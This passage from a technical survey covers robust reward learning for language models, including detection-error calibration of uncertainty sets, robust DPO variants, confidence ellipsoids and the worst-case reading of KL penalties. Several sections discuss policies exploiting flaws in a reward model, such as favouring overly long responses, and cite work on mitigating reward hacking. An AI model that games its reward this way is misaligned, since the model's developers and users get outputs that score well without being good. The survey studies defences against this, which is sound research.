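With the method of Anderson and colleagues, one has to solve the decision problem before knowing whether the radius is reasonable. Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, instead calculate the radius in advance. They imagine testing the nominal model at a future date and choose two error rates: $e_1$, the chance of rejecting the nominal model when it is true, and $e_2$, the chance of keeping it when the alternative is true. An alternative belongs to the set if the best possible test would miss it more often than $e_2$ allows. The largest permitted shift is

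$$k = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-e_2) - \Phi^{-1}(e_1)}{\sqrt N}.$$

With the common choices of 5 and 20 per cent, $k$ is $2.48/\sqrt N$, or 0.175 for 200 observations. A detection error probability of 10 per cent gives a similar value, 0.18. The KL divergence over the whole record is at most 3.08, whatever the number of observations.

Balter and Pelsser prove that an alternative whose shift never exceeds $k$ is at least as hard to detect as one with a constant shift of $k$, even if its shift varies over time or in response to earlier outcomes. The set therefore includes distributions with a different shape from the nominal one.

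Their $N$ is how far into the future the decision maker expects the form of the nominal model to stay valid, and a larger $N$ gives a smaller uncertainty set. They argue that past data can't determine how wrong a model will be later, especially when the decision maker has already used those data to fit it.

### Objections from economics

Neither method gives a reason for choosing an error probability of 10 per cent rather than 5 or 20. Anderson and colleagues call their test too simple by design, since it compares only two models, treats them as equally likely and counts both mistakes as equally bad. Hansen and Sargent add that a real decision maker has to distinguish among many models at once. These simplifications matter because decisions can be very sensitive to the radius. In one of Balter and Pelsser's examples, stocks return 8 per cent a year with a volatility of 16 per cent, and a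 safe account pays 4 per cent. An investor with logarithmic utility who trusts this model would borrow to put 156 per cent of their wealth into stocks. If the radius is set using error rates of 5 and 20 per cent and a horizon of 100 years, the same investor puts in 1.25 per cent. With a horizon of 200 years, the share is 47 per cent. It is hard to justify choosing one of these horizons over the other.

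Balter and Pelsser also object that the worst-case model used for the calibration depends on the decision problem. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a household that saves to smooth its spending. Its savings already protect it from brief losses of income, so the malevolent agent makes income changes last longer. A household with a different plan would face a different worst case, just as the adversary in the three-response example lowers the reward of whichever response the policy favours most.

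The same penalty can therefore imply very different amounts of doubt. QuantEcon uses two models of American consumption, one in which a shock lasts forever and one in which it gradually fades. The penalty that gives a detection error probability of 10 per cent in the first model gives about 40 per cent in the second. Anderson and colleagues accept this and advise adjusting the penalty to each environment. Balter and Pelsser's radius avoids this problem because it depends only on the two error rates and the horizon.

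Sims makes a more basic criticism in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*. He regards worst-case methods as "appealing shortcut approximations" to standard decision theory, in which people assign probabilities to the possible models and maximise expected utility. On this view, a worst case deserves attention only if it is believable. Hansen and Sargent partly agree, since they begin their 2016 paper with a remark by the statistician I. J. Good that a worst-case decision is reasonable only if the worst case itself is. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), they say that the penalties express the decision maker's own concerns, and suggest varying them to see how the worst case changes. Detection probabilities are probably best used in the same way, to express a radius in terms that people can judge, though someone still has to make that judgement.

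### Applying the rule to a reward model

Economists developed the rule for investment, saving and asset prices, so the results for reward models here are inferences. Suppose a reward model predicts that response A beats response B 70 per cent of the time, and labellers have compared them 200 times. Each comparison has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}$, or 0.46. For a detection error probability of 10 per cent, the permitted shift in the win rate is 0.18 standard deviations, or about 0.08, so the set contains win rates from about 0.62 to 0.78. In the Bradley–Terry model, the nominal reward gap is 0.85, and the ends of this range change it by roughly 0.4 in either direction.

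Other numbers of comparisons give the following limits.

| Comparisons of A with B | Win rates in the set | Possible change in the reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.16 to 1 | no upper limit |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | no limit |

With four comparisons, the set even includes a model in which A always wins, which implies an infinite reward gap. Under the nominal model, A would win all four comparisons 24 per cent of the time, and the analyst would wrongly pick the alternative. The analyst never errs when the alternative is true, so the detection error probability, the average of the two error rates, is 12 per cent. With no comparisons, it is 50 per cent for every alternative.

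When there are many pairs of responses, they share one budget. Let $n_i$ be the number of comparisons of pair $i$, with nominal win rate $p_i$ and alternative win rate $q_i$. For small shifts, a detection error probability of 10 per cent allows

$$\sum_i n_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i \,\|\, p_i) \le 3.3.$$

Changing the win rate of a pair that nobody has compared adds nothing to this sum. An adversary could therefore lower the reward of an unfamiliar response without limit, however many other responses labellers had compared. A language model gives some probability to almost every response, so every policy's worst-case reward would be minus infinity and the max-min problem could not rank policies. A developer could prevent this by restricting rewards to a fixed range, but that range would then limit the adversary in place of the radius, and the detection rule provides no way to choose it.

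Real reward models give similar rewards to similar responses, so comparisons of one pair also provide evidence about other pairs. This evidence bounds the uncertainty set only for differences that vary independently in the data. If longer answers are always better in the training data, as in the earlier example, no number of such comparisons would distinguish a model that rewards length from one that rewards quality.

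In the consumption example, people's decisions don't affect how consumption grows, so each new quarter of data helps test the model that matters to them. Reward training changes the policy's responses, so in Balter and Pelsser's terms the training itself may shorten how long the nominal model stays valid.

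## Where can the ball be placed in reward learning, and in what distance?

The errors a radius allows depend on what the uncertainty set surrounds and how distance is measured. A radius of 0.1 can allow one label in ten to flip, a 70 per cent preference to fall to 56 per cent, or a score to drop by a tenth of a point. Researchers have placed sets around the preference data, the parameters of the reward model and the rewards themselves.

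### Around the whole preference distribution

Most of the sets around preference data come from work on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a training method that skips the separate reward model. It reverses the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that any policy $\pi$ implies a reward of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, apart from a constant for each prompt. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the implied reward gap and the training loss are

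$$m = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad \ell = -\log \sigma(m).$$

Xu and colleagues, whose ball surrounds the whole distribution of prompts, responses and labels, can't find the worst average loss exactly for a language model, so they approximate it. For the Wasserstein ball, they add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

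$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i) + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell(z_i)\|^2},$$

where $z_i$ is a comparison in numerical form. The penalty discourages policies whose loss would change a lot if the comparisons were slightly different, as judged by the cost of moving probability. Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified cost among the choices that can make such methods fail.

For the KL ball, they give comparison $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell(z_i)/\tau}$, so that training concentrates on the comparisons the policy gets most wrong. A smaller temperature $\tau$ corresponds to a larger ball. This is the malevolent agent of the previous section, with $\tau$ in place of the penalty $\theta$, and again fixing $\tau$ does not fix the radius. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every comparison has a loss of 0.69, all the weights are equal, and the implied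 radius is zero. The radius grows as the losses spread out. A comparison whose loss is 0.05 above another's gets 1.6 times its weight at $\tau = 0.1$, and 22,000 times its weight at $\tau = 0.005$, the smallest value Xu and colleagues report.

Both $\rho$ and $\tau$ are hyperparameters, and Xu and colleagues report one or two values of each per model. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by a reward model. The table gives the scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions.

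| Model size | DPO | KL version | Wasserstein version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.53 ($\tau=0.1$), 0.56 ($\tau=0.05$) | 0.49 ($\rho=0.005$), 0.52 ($\rho=0.01$) |
| 3 billion | 0.55 | 0.74 ($\tau=0.005$) | 0.62 ($\rho=0.005$) |
| 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.75 ($\tau=0.01$), 0.72 ($\tau=0.005$) | not tested |

The larger set did better with the smallest model and slightly worse with the largest. Other tests gave mixed results. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the KL version raised the score on hard mathematics problems from 0.03 to more than 0.2, but lowered the score on a multi-step reasoning test from 0.44 to about 0.35.

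A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues tested the kind of change that these sets are meant for. They trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured fearful text, then evaluated it as the preferences shifted towards angry text. Ordinary DPO lost much of its performance, while both robust versions stayed stable. But neither experiment measures whether the true reward falls as training continues, so they provide little evidence about overoptimization.

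For a simplified class of policies, the bound on the error in the robust policy's parameters also shrinks more slowly, like $n^{-1/4}$ compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap. Their guarantee also requires good data coverage under every distribution in the set. A ball large enough to include a distribution concentrated on a few comparisons would violate that condition.

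Xu and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Mandal and others, who use total variation balls for both DPO and standard RLHF. If such a ball contains only reweightings of the data, a radius of 0.1 lets an adversary move a tenth of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest loss. A KL ball spreads the extra weight more smoothly.

### Around each preference label

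An adversary who can change the whole distribution can also put weight on prompts and responses that are very unlikely to occur. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, think guarding against this is needlessly cautious. They treat the prompts and responses as reliable and allow only the preferences to be wrong. They reason that a developer can collect new responses as the policy changes, whereas more data won't remove inconsistency in people's judgements. This argument is weaker if the developer trains on a fixed dataset, because the policy may then move towards responses unlike those in the data.

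Their method needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. The set for each comparison contains every probability $p$ with

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho,$$

which is a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$. The worst case is $q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ if the policy currently favours the first response and $q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ if it favours the second, with both limited to between 0 and 1. The effect is to add a penalty of $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\,|m|$ to the loss, apart from that limit. The penalty shrinks the implied reward gap, most strongly when people are divided.

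The table shows the gap that minimises the robust loss for a single pair at the three radii that Kim and colleagues tested.

| People preferring the first response | Gap with no adversary | $\rho=0.008$ | $\rho=0.03$ | $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.72 | 1.42 |

Once the set includes an even split, the best gap is zero and the comparison no longer affects the policy. At $\rho = 0.1$ this happens for any preference weaker than about 65 per cent.

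The chi-squared rule described earlier sets $\rho$ at 3.84 divided by the number of samples, so of these radii, 0.008 suits a preference rate estimated from 480 votes, 0.03 suits 128 votes, and 0.1 suits 38. Kim and colleagues instead tried several values.

Many datasets have only one vote per comparison. The estimate $q$ is then 0 or 1, the uncertainty set contains only $q$, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. It therefore does not account for error in the comparisons with the least evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing a label of 1 with $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$, which adds another parameter to choose.

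They tested the method on 60,000 comparisons with Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft. A separate reward model defined the true preferences, and they mixed in reversed preferences as noise. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the trained model's response scored higher than the dataset's preferred response. Dr. DPO is an earlier robust method based on the KL divergence.

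| Method | No noise | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | **29.1** | 21.4 |
| $\rho = 0.008$ | **32.6** | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| $\rho = 0.03$ | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | **24.1** |

Kim and colleagues write that their method wins at every noise level on this measure, but in their own results both alternatives do better at 30 per cent noise. When a language model judged the responses instead, ordinary DPO beat their method at all three radii with no noise and with 30 per cent noise, and lost to it at all three with 60 per cent.

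At 60 per cent noise, most preference labels are reversed. If 90 per cent of people prefer a response, the figure in the noisy data is 42 per cent. Every preference in the noisy data lies between 40 and 60 per cent, so at $\rho = 0.1$ the set for each one includes an even split, and the robust loss is lowest when the policy does not change. The largest set probably did best here because it stopped the policy from learning reversed preferences, but it would also have stopped the policy from learning correct preferences of the same strength.

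Kim and colleagues also fixed $\rho$ at 0.1 in a public health task, where a language model writes rules for deciding which mothers should receive a phone call from a health worker. Without added noise, ordinary DPO won 55 per cent of comparisons and the robust method 35 per cent. With 30 per cent noise, DPO won 45 per cent and the robust method 64 per cent. Oddly, the robust method did much better with noise than without, though chance may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues estimated each preference from ten queries to a language model, and the chi-squared rule would give a radius of 0.38 for that number of queries.

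### Separate radii for groups, prompts and labels

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) divides the uncertainty into three parts, each with its own radius. The first is the mix of groups in the data, such as different kinds of users, with its radius measured in total variation distance. The second is the distribution of prompts within each group, measured by the squared distance between the prompts' numerical representations. The third is the label on each comparison, which may flip with probability up to $\rho$. The responses stay fixed.

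For the labels, the worst case adds $\rho\,m$ to the loss whenever the gap $m$ is positive. With one vote per comparison, ordinary DPO can always reduce its loss by making the gap larger. The robust loss is lowest at a finite gap,

$$m^\star = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},$$

which is 4.6 for $\rho = 0.01$, 2.9 for $\rho = 0.05$ and zero for $\rho = 0.5$ or more. This set therefore has an effect even when nobody has voted twice on the same pair.

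To make training practical, Jian and Yang limit how far each prompt can move and use a fixed penalty for moving it, instead of solving for the penalty that matches the radius. The resulting prompt set therefore approximates the Wasserstein ball, as in Xu and colleagues' work.

They compared the methods on data about emotions, using six groups that a clustering algorithm found. The table gives the percentage of preferences that a model with 0.5 billion parameters predicted correctly when the groups, prompts and preferences all changed at once.

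| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Wasserstein DPO (Xu and colleagues) | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| Group radius only | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| Prompt radius only | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Label radius only | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| All three radii | **85.3** | **79.9** |

Allowing for changes in the prompts gave most of the benefit, and allowing only for changes in the groups slightly lowered accuracy. With a different 1-billion-parameter model, the single Wasserstein ball did worse than ordinary DPO on nine of ten measures, while the three-part set still had the best average accuracy under every kind of change. The models were small and the changes artificial, but the results suggest that it helps to describe each kind of change in the data separately.

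It helps even more to know the exact form of the error. When Jian and Yang flipped training labels at random, the most accurate method was designed to correct for random flips. Their own method did best when an attacker flipped a large share of the labels, choosing the comparisons with the clearest preferences.

The label radius had only a modest effect on the instruction-following test that Xu and colleagues also used. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.6 with a label radius of zero, 79.6 with 0.005 and 77.5 with 0.01, compared with 75.4 for ordinary DPO. On hard mathematics problems, this ordinary DPO model scored 19.5 per cent, whereas the one that Xu and colleagues trained scored 3 per cent. The training data and settings differed, but the comparison suggests that some of the large gains Xu and colleagues report came from avoiding damage that ordinary DPO does only in some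 setups.

### Around the reward parameters

A set around the parameters of the reward model can include different errors for different responses. Suppose the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features. In practice, developers can get the features by removing the last layer of a trained language model. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that the first one wins. The comparisons then provide an average amount of information about $\theta$ equal to

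$$\hat I = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top.$$

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use a matrix like this to build a *confidence ellipsoid*, the set of all $\theta$ with $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top \hat I\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le q^2/n$. Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimate and $q$ sets the confidence level. The lowest reward that the ellipsoid allows for a response is

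$$\hat\theta\cdot\phi(x,y) - q\,\sqrt{\frac{\phi(x,y)^\top \hat I^{-1} \phi(x,y)}{n}}.$$

The second term is the allowance for error. It is large when the response has features that seldom differed between the responses people compared.

Suppose a reward model has two features, clarity and length, both measured relative to a typical response. In 1,000 comparisons between closely matched responses, the difference in clarity has a standard deviation of 1, the difference in length has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The table gives the allowance at $q = 1.96$ for a response whose clarity is 1.

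| Length of the response | Allowance, 1,000 comparisons | Allowance, 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.37 |

The allowance grows with length much as an engineer's uncertainty weight grows with frequency. A hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind would make every allowance ten times smaller, but the longest response would still have an allowance about 30 times that of a typical-length response. Comparisons between short and long responses would change this ratio. If length had never varied in the comparisons, the allowance for a longer response would be unlimited, as it was under the detection rule.

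The ellipsoid relies on the assumption that the reward is linear in the chosen features, whereas an engineer would rely on physics. If extra length helps at first and then does harm, the reward is not linear in length, and the calculated allowance for error on very long responses could be far too small.

The value of $q$ also depends on what the set must cover. For a single response chosen in advance, $q = 1.96$ gives 95 per cent confidence. For the ellipsoid to contain the true $\theta$ at the same confidence level, and so cover every response at once, $q$ must be about 4.3 with 10 features and about 65 with 4,096. This resembles the earlier choice between covering a distribution and covering only the decision.

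Liu, Lu and Sun also allow some labellers to be more reliable than others, by multiplying the reward gap by a scale that depends on information about the labeller. When the gap is 0.85, a labeller with a scale of 1 chooses the better response 70 per cent of the time, one with a scale of 2 does so 85 per cent of the time, and one with a scale of 0 guesses. A labeller with a negative scale tends to choose the worse response. Estimating the scales along with the rewards generally makes the allowances larger, because there are more numbers to estimate from the same data. In simulations with only five parameters and between 200 and 600 comparisons, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true values 95 to 96 per cent of the time.

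Liu, Lu and Sun apply the lower limit to best-of-$n$ sampling by choosing the response with the highest worst-case reward. Their bound on the resulting loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and depends on how well the data cover the best responses. The data need not cover bad responses well, since poor coverage only makes the method less likely to choose them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analysed the same kind of reward model earlier, and Liu, Lu and Sun cite that analysis among methods whose lower limits hold for a finite sample. Liu, Lu and Sun's own intervals are exact only in the limit of many comparisons.

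Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a similar formula with a different source of data. They train a reward model whose internal features keep as little information as possible beyond what predicts preferences. They then measure how far a response's features $h$ lie from the features of the reference policy's responses, whose distribution has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They use the *Mahalanobis distance*, $\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference policy's features vary little.

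Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses exploiting the reward model stood out as having large distances. They penalise such responses during training and prove that the penalty is equivalent to optimising a pessimistic reward in the space of these features. But their distance depends on which responses the reference policy gives, and the ellipsoid depends on which responses people have compared. If the reference policy often varies in length but the labelled pairs do not, only the ellipsoid would assign a large allowance to long responses. (An ensemble of reward models is another way to estimate where the scores are uncertain.)

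### Equal errors in every reward

The simplest set around the rewards allows each one to be wrong by up to $d$, independently of the others. The adversary then lowers every reward by $d$, and the worst case for a policy is

$$\min_{|r(y)-\hat r(y)|\le d} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] - d.$$

Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy is the same for every $d$. In the three-response example, where A, B and C have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the value-robust policy chooses A whether $d$ is 0.1 or 100. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this, because the penalty doesn't depend on $d$.

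The earlier version of the example limited the total error to $d$, and at $d = 0.5$ the policy split evenly between A and B. If the errors add up to at most 0.5, then each of them is at most 0.5, so the new set contains every reward in the old one and many more. Yet the larger set produces no hedging. Spreading the policy over several responses helps only against a single budget. When each response has its own allowance, the adversary can lower all of them at once. (A regret-robust policy would still hedge, because lowering every reward equally leaves its shortfall unchanged.)

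### Rewards that rank policies in the same way

Equal shifts belong to a wider class of changes that alter rewards without changing which policy is better. In tasks with many steps, *potential-based reward shaping* assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount on average, so the ranking stays the same.

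In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary uncertainty sets contain many rewards that differ only in this way. They keep only one reward from each equivalent group. According to their main theorem, every policy has the same worst-case value over the smaller set as over the original.

The theorem assumes that the potential is zero at a common starting state, so that the discarded terms add nothing to any policy's total. The introductory example shows why this matters, using two actions that lead to the same next state and each earn between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change which action is better, so each pair of rewards is reduced to a single representative. This can be done by subtracting either the second reward or the average from both.

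These choices can change the max-min answer. In the original set, every policy has a worst case of 0, when both actions earn nothing. After subtracting the second action's reward, the first action has a worst case of −1 and the second has 0, so the value-robust policy always takes the second. After subtracting the average, either action alone has a worst case of −0.5, while an even split has 0. The answer can change because the shift affects which reward is worst, even though each reward still ranks the policies the same way.

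This matters for language models because their learned rewards have no natural zero, so a designer who puts an uncertainty set around them also has to choose a baseline for each reward.

When the theorem's assumption holds, discarding the redundant rewards does not change the problem, so any improvement must come from making it easier to solve. In a small grid world, Liu, Summa and colleagues found that a substantial part of the ordinary adversary's updates consisted of changes that could not affect the ranking. Removing those changes led to a policy with a higher worst-case reward.

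They also tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, where they learned the potential with a neural network. Average scores under the original rewards rose by 9 to 108 per cent across eight tasks. For a simulated walking robot trained with badly disturbed rewards, the score improved from −260 to −188. Adding back the discarded part of the reward step by step lowered the score to −260 again, which is good evidence that removing that part caused the improvement. But the same kind of robot scored about 3,000 with undisturbed rewards, so both policies had failed at the task. None of these experiments used human preferences.

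### Unequal errors

Independent allowances become useful when they differ between responses. Suppose A is unusually long, and the comparisons justify an allowance of 0.9 for A but only 0.2 for B and C. The worst-case rewards are then 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.0 for C, so the policy chooses B. The table compares this set with the two earlier ones, and includes the case where A scored well only because it is long and its true reward is 0.3.

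| Allowed error | Value-robust policy | Reward if the scores are right | Reward if A is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in total | A and B equally | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 for each response | A alone | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 for A, 0.2 for B and C | B alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The shape of the set matters as much as its size here, and no single radius for all three responses would lead to the third policy. That policy does well because the designer had reason to doubt A in particular. A confidence ellipsoid would provide that reason if few of the labelled responses were as long as A, but not if the labellers had compared many long responses and consistently overrated them.

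## What uncertainty set do a KL penalty and a reward ensemble already imply?

Training a policy with a KL penalty already optimises it against a worst-case reward, even if the developer never chose an uncertainty set. Penalising disagreement among several reward models is a similar precaution. Adding an explicit uncertainty set to either method may therefore guard against the same error twice.

### The worst reward behind a KL penalty

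For any policy $\pi$, the penalised proxy reward equals a worst case over a set of rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \min_{r'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r'] \quad \text{over all } r' \text{ with } \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(\hat r - r')/\beta}\big] \le 1.$$

To see why, let $\Delta(y) = \hat r(y) - r'(y)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response $y$, and write $q(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$. The constraint then requires the values of $q$ to add up to at most 1. Since $\Delta = \beta\log(q/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the policy's average loss is

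$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Delta(y) = \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is smallest, at zero, when $q = \pi$. The adversary therefore does most damage by charging each response

$$\Delta(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5 has its reward reduced by 0.62. If the policy makes a response less likely, the penalty is negative, so the adversary raises that response's reward. This increases the policy's expected reward only slightly, because the policy seldom gives that response, and the constraint then lets the adversary cut the rewards of other responses further.

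The table shows the result for the three responses from the introduction, with a reference probability of one third each and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Response | Proxy reward | Policy | Charge | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 53% | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.8 | 36% | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.2 | 11% | −0.56 | 0.76 |

The worst-case rewards are all equal. If one were higher, the policy could do better by giving that response more often.

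Several groups proved versions of this result. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) showed that any convex penalty on the policy corresponds to an adversary who incurs a penalty for changing the reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studied the common practice of rewarding a policy for varying its actions, which is the same as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant. Its constraint left out the reference policy, so its uncertainty set excluded the original reward, and a stronger KL penalty seemed to give less robustness. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) resolved this by restoring the reference policy, and derived the set and the adversary's penalties given above.

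*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts from an uncertainty set and derives the penalty. A ball of radius $d$ around the rewards, in any norm, gives a penalty of $d$ times the dual norm of the policy's probabilities. This explains why only one of the two earlier error limits made the policy hedge. A limit on the total error penalises the largest probability, while an equal limit on each response's error penalises the sum of the probabilities, which is always 1 and so doesn't affect the choice of policy. The penalty is also much faster to compute. Evaluating one policy in a small grid world took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds when solving the worst-case problem directly.

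### What the KL set leaves out

Every reward in the KL set gives the reference policy an average at least as high as the proxy reward does, because the exponential function is convex. The set therefore contains no reward that lowers A and leaves B and C alone. Adding a large enough constant to every response brings such a reward into the set, but the guarantee weakens by the same constant. For any true reward $r$,

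$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(\hat r - r)/\beta}\big].$$

Suppose again that A is really worth 0.3. At $\beta = 0.5$ the last term is 0.35, so the guarantee falls from 0.76 to 0.41. The policy actually earns 0.47, slightly more than the reference policy's 0.43. At $\beta = 0.1$ the guarantee is 0.31 and the policy earns 0.36, so training has made it worse than the reference policy. (The last term can even be infinite if the errors are heavy-tailed.)

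The KL penalty on a response depends only on how much the policy changes its probability. If the policy makes two responses equally more likely, they receive the same penalty, even if labellers have compared one of them many times and the other never. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly notes that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a stronger KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier.

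### What a chi-squared penalty changes

The charge also grows slowly as a response becomes more likely. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it grows too slowly to match the error a reward model could have. Suppose the root-mean-square error of the reward model is $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on a new policy's responses satisfies

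$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Huang and colleagues use a version of this bound for differences in reward, since only differences can be learned from comparisons. The chi-squared divergence thus measures how far accuracy on familiar responses carries over to new ones.

For example, let $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and suppose the policy raises one response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and scales down the rest. The reward model could overrate that response by as much as 3.2 without exceeding $\varepsilon$, because the response is so rare under the reference policy. The policy's true reward could then be 1.6 below its proxy reward, but a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ subtracts only 0.28.

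Huang and colleagues add half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. Apart from a constant that is the same for all responses, the charge becomes

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

which is about 50 for the response in the example, compared with 0.62. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the KL penalty alone allows the best policy to make a response up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before. The combined penalty limits the increase to about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are 22,000 and roughly 11.

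In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reference policy gives a safe response worth 0.5 half the time. It gives two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One rare response is worth 1, and the other is worth nothing, as are all the remaining responses. With $n = 1{,}000$, the data contain neither rare response about one time in seven, and the reward model may then rate the worthless one highly. When it does, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ leads the policy to give that response 96 per cent of the time, while the combined penalty holds it to 0.5 per cent. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.145$ also works well here, earning 0.47, but Huang and colleagues prove that in a harder example the KL penalty fails at every $\beta$.

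With the combined penalty, the number of comparisons required depends on how well the data cover the policy the developer hopes to match, rather than every policy that training might reach. This guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the labelled responses and that the model class can represent the best policy under the penalty. It also requires a suitable $\beta$, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the ideal value from data. The chi-squared penalty therefore improves the shape of the uncertainty set but does not determine its size.

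Sometimes no size is suitable. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared a safe policy, one that exploited a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward in each of several grid worlds. A penalty on distance from the safe policy helps only if some weight ranks the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. Such a weight exists only when the exploiting policy gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the policy trained on the true reward. In one version of the test, a suitable weight existed in all ten runs for one setting and in none for the other three, with both KL and chi-squared distances. In another version, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0 to 60 per cent.

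### Uncertainty about each reward

A KL penalty does not account for which reward scores are uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists several ways to estimate that uncertainty. The most common is to train an ensemble of reward models with different random seeds and measure how much they disagree. Another is to train one model to predict both a mean and a variance, but that variance describes noise in people's judgements, which can be large even when the model estimates the average preference accurately.

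Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one score from such an estimate. Let $p$ be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response. An adversary replaces it with $Q$ and pays $\theta$ times the KL divergence, as in the economists' multiplier preferences:

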